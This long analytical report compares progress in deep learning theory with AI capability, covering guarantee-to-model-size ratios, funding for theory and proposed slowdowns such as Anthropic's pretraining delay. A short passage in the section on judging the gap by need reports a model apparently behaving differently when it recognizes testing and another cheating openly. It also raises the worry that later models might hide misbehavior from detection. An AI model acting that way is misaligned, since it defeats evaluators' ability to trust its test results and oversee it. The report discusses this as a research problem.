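How much progress has sped up depends on the measure and on where one looks for the change. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that growth in the index had accelerated by 90% in April 2024, before the reasoning models came out. The 2026 analysis found acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models directly on getting them right. Epoch AI warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

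### The problem of units

The zero of the index is arbitrary, so a gain of 14 points can't be meaningfully converted into a percentage. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the best score rose from 136.6 to 162.5, or 19%. If Epoch AI had given its two reference models 30 and 50 points instead of 130 and 150, the same improvement would have been 71%. For the same reason, 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C. The index can show that models improved more in one year than in another, but it can't be used to calculate how long capability takes to double.

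Even when a measure has a true zero, people can disagree about whether progress is accelerating. A time horizon that grows from one hour to two, four and eight gains more hours at each step. On the logarithmic scale that Epoch AI used in its analysis, the steps are equal, so the same record counts as steady progress.

Understanding has no common scale, not even an arbitrary one. A mathematician might count the parameters a guarantee covers, an interpretability researcher might measure the share of pretraining compute an explanation recovers, and a forecaster might measure the share of removable error a theory removes. These quantities can't be converted into one another, let alone into the hours or index points used to measure capability. Anyone who wants a ratio has to choose a numerator and a denominator, and the choice can matter even within a single experiment, as it did for Jaffe and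 Sherburn's two measures of the same research runs.

### A worked ratio

The following calculation, original to this report, divides the number of parameters in the largest network with a non-vacuous guarantee by the number in the largest publicly documented model. It uses only sizes that developers have disclosed, which excludes most commercial models.

For 2017, the largest network with a guarantee is Dziugaite and Roy's, which has 2.4 million parameters. The calculation uses it again for 2022, because the first bounds described earlier that cover a network with a larger stated size are the GPT-2 bounds of 2023. The latest figure comes from the 2024 bounds for compressed versions of LLaMA2, whose largest model has 70 billion parameters.

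On the capability side, Noam Shazeer and colleagues described a language model with 137 billion parameters in 2017. In 2022, Google released the weights of its Switch Transformer, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026.

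| Year | Largest network with a guarantee | Largest documented model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.4 million | 137 billion | 0.0018% (1 in 57,000) |
| 2022 | 2.4 million | 1.6 trillion | 0.00015% (1 in 670,000) |
| 2026 | 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 2.5% (1 in 40) |

Neither theory's apparent decline relative to practice until 2022 nor its almost 17,000-fold gain over the next four years deserves much trust. Most of the early decline would disappear if one of the image networks with a bound in 2022 had 20 million parameters. The later rise comes from two papers by overlapping teams, who moved from images to language models. The denominators are also debatable, because Alibaba researchers described a model with 10 trillion parameters in 2021 but didn't release it. Counting it would cut the 2022 ratio to about a sixth of its value and the 2026 ratio to 0.7%.

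Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its many subnetworks, or experts, to process each token. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), it activates 16 of its 896 experts, or 104 billion parameters in total. LLaMA2 uses all its parameters on every token, so it is two-thirds as large as Kimi K3 if only active parameters are counted. The largest documented model would then be Google's PaLM from 2022, which uses all of its 540 billion parameters, and the 2026 ratio would be 13%.

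Replacing model size with another measure of capability can reverse the trend. The largest network with a guarantee has grown about 3.1-fold a year since 2017, while the largest documented model has grown only 1.4-fold a year, so theory is catching up with model size. But training compute has grown fivefold a year and METR's time horizon recently about sevenfold, so theory is falling behind both. No ratio can be calculated for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

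Most of the progress also disappears if the numerator is the tightness of the bound. For ImageNet, the best bound whose prior didn't depend on the data guaranteed an accuracy of 3.5% in 2018 and 6.5% in 2022. The best network in Than and Phan's list classifies 88.2% of the test images correctly. The guarantee would take more than a century to reach that figure at the rate from 2018 to 2022, though two points are too few to establish a trend.

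Newer bounds for language models aren't always tighter either. The 2023 bound for the smallest GPT-2 was 3.5 bits per token better than uniform guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of features in use instead of the number of weights, and for the same model it beats guessing by only 0.8 bits. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound is vacuous. For Gemma-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, the bound beats guessing by 4.4 bits. The 2023 and 2026 methods don't bound quite the same thing, so the smaller margin on GPT-2 isn't evidence of a decline.

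The tightest bounds for large models cover only fine-tuning. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned billion-parameter models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Their bounds guarantee an accuracy within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' actual accuracy. The pretrained model existed before anyone drew the fine-tuning examples, so the bound has to count only the bits that describe the change to its weights. To keep that number of bits extremely small, they first trained a strong model and then taught a second one to imitate it with very few adjustable numbers. Under the simple description-length formula, a 100-bit change and 10,000 training problems give a margin of 6 percentage points, whatever the size of the model.

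This is useful to someone who wants to know whether fine-tuning has merely memorized its examples, but it also makes the ratio easy to inflate. Anyone who fine-tuned Kimi K3 in the same way and got a good result could raise the ratio to 100% without any new mathematics or any explanation of what Kimi K3 learned in pretraining.

If only unmodified networks count, the ratio is zero for 2017 and 2022, because all the bounds described for those years apply to altered copies. For 2026, Than and Phan's largest network, with 645 million parameters, would give 0.023%, but their proof seems to be wrong, and Bazinet and colleagues classify their guarantees as vacuous. Without that result, the 2026 ratio is also zero unless held-out data are allowed. Bazinet and colleagues' own method uses held-out data to cover GPT-2, which gives about 0.004% for the smallest version. But if held-out data are allowed,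 an ordinary test set gives a tight guarantee for a network of any size, so the ratio is 100%.

### Measures from other sciences

People have also tried to measure progress in other fields where it has no natural unit. In 2018, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields and say which was more important. Physicists favored the discoveries of the 1910s to 1930s. In chemistry and medicine, later discoveries did slightly better than earlier ones, but the improvement was small compared with the enormous growth in the number of scientists and their funding.

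A panel of experts could do the same for deep learning theory by comparing results in pairs. They might compare μP with the self-stabilization account of the edge of stability, or the first non-vacuous bounds with the derivation of a scaling exponent from text. Twenty results make 190 pairs, few enough for each panelist to judge a good share of them. A formula like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index could then turn their judgments into scores. If experts prefer one result to another three times out of four, its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. This would give understanding a scale roughly as good as the one for capability, though its zero would also be arbitrary.

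The scores would favor older results, which have had more time to prove useful. In 2022, for example, nobody could know how many model builders would adopt μP. Judging every result three years after publication would reduce this bias, but the scores would always be three years out of date. It is harder to account for what remains undiscovered, because the scores only compare discoveries with each other. If theorists produced better results every year but engineers moved on to new kinds of model even faster, the scores would reflect only the improvement in theory.

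Economists have measured research effort per unit of advance. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb showed in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher was contributing much less to the same rate of progress.

This method needs a unit of progress that stays the same for decades. Chip progress has such a unit, but deep learning theory has only candidates, such as halving the best error bound on a fixed dataset. Between 2018 and 2022, the best bound halved twice on MNIST but fell by less than a twentieth of a halving on ImageNet. By this measure, those four years of research were more than 40 times as productive on MNIST as on ImageNet. Counting explained phenomena instead would bring back the disagreement about what counts as explained. The number of researchers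 will also become a poorer measure of effort as language models do more of the work.

Advances in capability are becoming more expensive, so rising effort in theory wouldn't show that theory was falling behind. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year. If capability rises 14 index points a year, each extra point comes with an increase of about 9% in training cost. A fair comparison would track how quickly the resources needed for an advance grow in both theory and capability.

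### Judging the gap by need

Max Welling's idea of certifying systems for particular uses suggests measuring the gap between what people know about a system and what they need to know to use it safely, rather than the relative speed at which understanding and capability grow, which may be the wrong thing to measure. A program that sorts holiday photographs can be wrong fairly often without hurting anyone, so it hardly matters how far theory lags behind it.

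Testing can often supply the necessary knowledge about a system's reliability without a theory of how the network works. If a system passes all of n independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 tests, and less than once in a million takes about three million. The tests have to resemble the way people will use the system.

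Tests also become more expensive as models take on longer tasks. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks from Epoch AI and METR. Claude Opus 4.7 completed one of them in 14 hours for $251, and the two organizations think it would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. At that price, 3,000 tests would cost about $750,000, and three million about $750 million. A theory that let engineers predict some of the results would be worth much more here than for sorting photographs.

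More tests don't help if a model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did. METR took some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating, because OpenAI had detected and reported such behavior. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehavior. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the model learned in training, and neither generalization bounds nor scaling laws provide that information.

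The weakness of this approach is that nobody has defined "enough". A developer with a product to sell will probably accept less evidence than an insurer, and the people a failure would hurt may want more than either. The requirement also grows with capability, so speed matters again. In February 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) already described its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. If time horizons keep doubling every 129 days, adding tasks ten times as long would keep the test useful for only about 14 more months.

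Judging by need still has the advantage of identifying specific missing knowledge. For each use that developers are planning, researchers could list what someone would have to know to make it safe and estimate how soon models will be capable of it. They could then compare the growth of understanding and capability one use at a time, without measuring all understanding on a single scale.

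## Whether funding and research choices could change the balance

People who want to narrow the gap can try to speed up theory or slow down capability. Governments and foundations fund theory, but with a tiny fraction of what AI companies spend on research. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model. There is little evidence so far that either approach has narrowed the gap, and some theory also speeds up capability.

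### What funders spend on theory

In August 2020, the US National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation, a private charity that supports mathematics and basic science, gave two teams $10 million each over five years to study the foundations of deep learning. The University of California, Berkeley, led one team and Johns Hopkins University the other. That same month, the US Office of Naval Research gave a seven-university team $7.5 million over five years to develop a theory of deep learning, according to Rice University's *Researchers set sights on theory of deep learning* (2020).

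The Simons Foundation started a collaboration on the physics of learning in August 2025, with up to $2 million a year for four years and a possible three-year extension. Split equally among its 17 members, that is less than $120,000 each per year. The members include LeCun, who in 2017 called the comparison of machine learning with alchemy insulting.

NSF's *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offers up to 15 three-year awards a year, each worth $500,000 to $1.5 million. The last of its three deadlines passed in October 2026. NSF also supports institutes that only partly study theory. MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute* (2026) reports that annual funding for the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions will rise from $4 million to $4.98 million. Much of that institute's work uses AI to do physics, such as handling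 data from the Large Hadron Collider. Another NSF institute, at the University of Texas at Austin, gets $20 million over five years, according to the Austin Journal.

The largest recent fund is for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026, the UK government announced £27 million for the Alignment Project, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The money supports about 60 projects in eight countries, but only some of the projects are likely to involve learning theory.

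| Fund | Year | Amount | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF and Simons Foundation, foundations of deep learning | 2020 | $20 million over five years | $4 million |
| Office of Naval Research | 2020 | $7.5 million over five years | $1.5 million |
| NSF, mathematical foundations of AI | 2024–26 | Yearly rounds of new awards | Up to $8.5 million |
| Simons Foundation, physics of learning | 2025 | Up to $8 million over four years | Up to $2 million |
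| NSF, AI and fundamental interactions | 2026 | $24.9 million over five years | $4.98 million |
| UK Alignment Project | 2026 | £27 million, first round | — |

The American funds come to at most $19.5 million a year, including $4 million for the Texas institute and excluding the grants from 2020, which were due to end in 2025. The Information reported that OpenAI alone spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day, so a year of these grants would cover about 13 hours of OpenAI's spending.

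This ratio doesn't compare theory with practice, because the two budgets cover very different things. A company's research budget includes the compute for training its products, and it also pays for some theory and interpretability. University grants mostly pay for people, and a theorist costs far less than a training run. The ratio does show that a company could double these grants with a very small share of its research budget.

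### Whether money is the constraint

Some theoretical work needs more money. Cohen and colleagues tested their central flows on small networks because they lacked the compute to check larger ones. A grant could pay for that experiment now. ARC's researchers, by contrast, got stuck on a network with only 432 weights. They needed a new idea, and funding can only pay for more people and time to look for one.

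Plenty of people seem to want to work on learning theory. The MIT-led institute's 2026 summer school received nearly 600 applications for about 100 places, though many applicants may have been more interested in physics. Keeping them in research is harder. Of the eight fellows who have completed the institute's postdoctoral program, three have secured faculty positions, while others have gone to leading AI companies or startups. Some of the money spent on training theorists therefore helps companies build models.

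Funding is also unsteady. DIGIT reported that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, called alignment "under-resourced" when the Alignment Project began. In February 2026, the government promised a second round of grants for the summer. The institute later wrote on the project's page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A doctoral student needs several years of support, so a single round of grants does little to build a field.

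Nobody can tell from the record what the grants achieved. Theorists explained the edge of stability and neural collapse soon after the 2020 awards, but they might have done so without the money. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren did this for US health research in 2011 and found that a standard grant led to only about one extra publication over five years, partly because many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. NSF could run the same comparison on its rounds from 2024 to 2026, counting predictions that later held up instead of publications.

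NSF's case for funding theory also looks weaker in one respect than it did in May 2024, when the agency warned that gaps in the foundations would "soon limit advances in machine learning" and that more compute and experimentation alone were unlikely to close them. Progress has since sped up on most of Epoch AI's measures of capability. The gaps in understanding may be as serious as NSF thought, but they haven't stopped engineers from improving models.

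### What the field rewards

Researchers also choose topics that will get their papers accepted and cited. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML. The six most common justifications for the work in those papers were performance, generalization, quantitative evidence, efficiency, novelty and use of past work. Understanding was not among them. This doesn't prove that reviewers undervalue understanding, because a method that thousands of engineers use will collect more citations than an explanation of the method.

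Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, blames reviewers more directly, arguing that they give a "complexity premium" to large models and elaborate mathematics because they treat them as signs of depth. Experimenters then have to beat benchmarks, which may not reveal why a method works, and theorists have to prove strong theorems, often about networks so idealized that the results predict nothing about real ones. Large laboratories have the resources for both kinds of work, while a small group with a simple, sharp idea may struggle to publish it. The argument is plausible, but Diaz-Rodriguez offers no data on how often reviewers reject such papers.

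The proposed remedy is to take an idea from a simple setting, work out how it would appear in a modern network, and design a cheap experiment to look for it. One example is the margin. For a line separating two groups of points, the margin is the distance from the line to the nearest point. Theorists proved that gradient descent on certain losses keeps turning the line toward the widest possible margin, even after it classifies every training point correctly. If something similar happens in deep networks, their margins, corrected for the growing size of the weights, should keep increasing after the training error reaches zero. Lyu and Li observed this in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR images.

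Proofs can guide experiments, which makes the choice between them less stark. A proof about a linear model can't guarantee anything about a deep network, but it can help researchers decide what to measure, and a small laboratory can afford the measurement. Many of the clearest successes in deep learning theory followed this pattern, including self-stabilization and μP. A reviewer who required a fully general theorem or a record benchmark score would have had reason to reject some of them.

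Conferences could test whether reviewing standards matter by giving a random half of their reviewers Diaz-Rodriguez's advice to judge an idea by whether its predictions are clear and could fail. A few years later, they could compare how many predictions from each half's accepted papers had held up.

Better reviewing wouldn't give theorists access to the largest models. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, and the finished weights don't show how training unfolded. To study that, researchers need copies saved during training. Liu and Gore could follow the Pythia models through training because the developers had published such copies, but the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters. The Alignment Project offers its researchers cloud computing, which helps them run experiments but doesn't let them examine a company's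 training runs.

Companies have begun to give some outsiders access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators check safety practices and report incidents, but a similar arrangement could let theorists register a prediction about a large training run and then check it against the result. This would cost the company very little, since it is already paying for the run.

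### When theory speeds up capability

The most serious objection to spending more on theory is that useful theory also makes models better, so the gap may not shrink even if understanding advances. Simon and colleagues list faster training and better performance for the same compute among the practical benefits they expect. NSF also hopes that new mathematics will lead to methods that need less data and compute.

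The size of the effect can be estimated from the growth of training compute, which has been about fivefold a year. If an old method needs s times as much compute as a new one, adopting the new method is worth about

time gained in years = ln s / ln 5

The learning-rate advice from Schaipp and colleagues saved 6–7% of compute on a small model. If it worked equally well on the largest models, it would bring the next level of capability forward by about two weeks. A result that cut the compute needed by a sixth would bring that level forward by about six weeks, and a result that halved it would bring the level forward by about five months.

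Competition makes developers unlikely to respond to cheaper training by spending less. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies describe intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

So far, theory has probably not accelerated capability much. On a logarithmic scale, advances other than the transformer and the Chinchilla rule made up 12% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. If theory were responsible for all of that 12%, it would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2.6, equivalent to about seven months at today's rate of growth. This estimate excludes savings on tuning, where μP has helped most, although builders would have achieved some of those savings by trial and error anyway. The objection applies more strongly to the theory that Simon and colleagues hope for than to existing theory.

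Some research adds to understanding without making training cheaper or directly helping engineers reach a lower loss. For example, proving a guarantee about a trained network doesn't change its weights, and Dziugaite and Roy even accepted lower accuracy to get their guarantee. Other examples include methods for detecting whether a model behaves differently during tests, explanations of why a safety technique works, and proofs that a certain kind of test can't reveal a certain kind of failure.

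Research aimed at understanding models can also make them more capable or more widely used. A researcher who finds the part of a network responsible for an error may also learn how to fix it, and a company might deploy a model more widely if it had a good guarantee about it. Scaling laws add to both understanding and capability, because developers can use the formula that forecasts a model's loss to decide how to allocate their compute.

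Funders who mainly want to narrow the gap could therefore ask applicants what a developer would do differently if the project succeeded. An answer such as "train the same model for half the price" is a reason to doubt that the project will help understanding catch up, though not a reason to reject it, since it may still explain something important. The aims of understanding models and improving them mix easily. Researchers at NSF's Texas institute, for example, study the foundations of machine learning but have also contributed to OpenCLIP and DataComp, which improve how AI systems process images together with text.

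### AI systems as theorists

AI systems can now prove difficult theorems, so they might do much of the theoretical work. They should be most useful where people have already stated the problem precisely. Extending the theorem in Telgarsky's coin example from two coins to three is a good candidate. An AI system could attempt thousands of proofs, and a proof checker could reject the invalid ones. A checker should also catch errors like the one that seems to undermine Than and Phan's bounds.

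But a proof checker can't check whether the assumptions describe a network that anyone uses. Many of the biggest questions also aren't yet precise enough for there to be something to prove. Nobody has precisely stated the Discretization Hypothesis, for example, or defined what counts as a feature. An AI system might help with this too, but researchers would have to judge the results by experiments and by whether they find the definitions useful.

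To narrow the gap, AI would also have to speed up theory more than it speeds up engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. If theory had sped up by less than that, AI would be widening the gap at Anthropic even if it proved new theorems. No comparable estimate exists for theory. Mathematics suits AI because proofs are easy to check, but companies have stronger reasons to use their models for capabilities research.

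Some people expect that AI will eventually explain itself, making human theorists unnecessary. Whether this would close the gap depends on what the explanation is for. If an AI system wrote a 10,000-page theory that correctly predicted the result of every training run, engineers could use its predictions without reading it, as people use weather forecasts, and check them by experiment. For engineering, this would be nearly as good as understanding the theory.

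Oversight is different because more tests may not settle whether a model hides its misbehavior during tests. People would have to trust an explanation of the model, and if a similar model wrote that explanation, both models might have the same flaw. Simon and colleagues are right that people need to be able to follow the theory in this case, though it might be enough for people to understand the main argument, choose for themselves which predictions to test, and leave the algebra to a proof checker.

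In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes an extreme in which models build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it happen.

### Slowing capability down

Amodei proposes giving safety work time to catch up. In his November essay, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each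 new leading model before using it for research on making future models more capable.

The training delay probably matters less than its length suggests. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group considers this a slight underestimate. Research continues while the training run waits, so Anthropic can start in January with better methods than it had in November.

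The waiting period works differently because it delays the use of each model in building the next. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days, and each one makes its researchers 10% faster than the last. With a 60-day wait, the researchers always use the previous model, so they keep working but about 9% more slowly than they could. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work.

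Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the model, a 14-day wait delayed ASI by 37 days. These figures agree with Lifland's, but they aren't independent evidence because both depend on the same assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research.

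In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The 126 days from a 60-day wait are about a third of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14 days. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

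Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and was using the time to refine them. Another replied that the company was also making other sacrifices, including transferring staff. The embedded evaluators could help settle such doubts, since they can see what the company's computers and employees are doing.

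The staff transfer may do more for understanding than the delay. The hundred staff outnumber the members of the Simons collaboration about six to one, and they will work with models that few academics can examine. But alignment work includes a lot of testing, monitoring and retraining, which can make a model safer without explaining it. Nobody outside the company yet knows how many of the hundred will study why its training methods work.

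Extra time also helps some kinds of research more than others. Amodei argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He considers today's models a rich source of insight. His argument is convincing for research on deception and cheating, which a small network can't do in any interesting way. It applies less to learning theory, where researchers have learned a great deal from networks that add two numbers or sort short lists, so they could have used an extra year in 2023 and could still use one now.

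Theorists have usually needed longer than any of these delays. The median lag for the nine phenomena dated earlier was two years, even by the looser standard. A four-month delay would help only with problems already close to a solution, unless AI systems or more researchers make theoretical work much faster.
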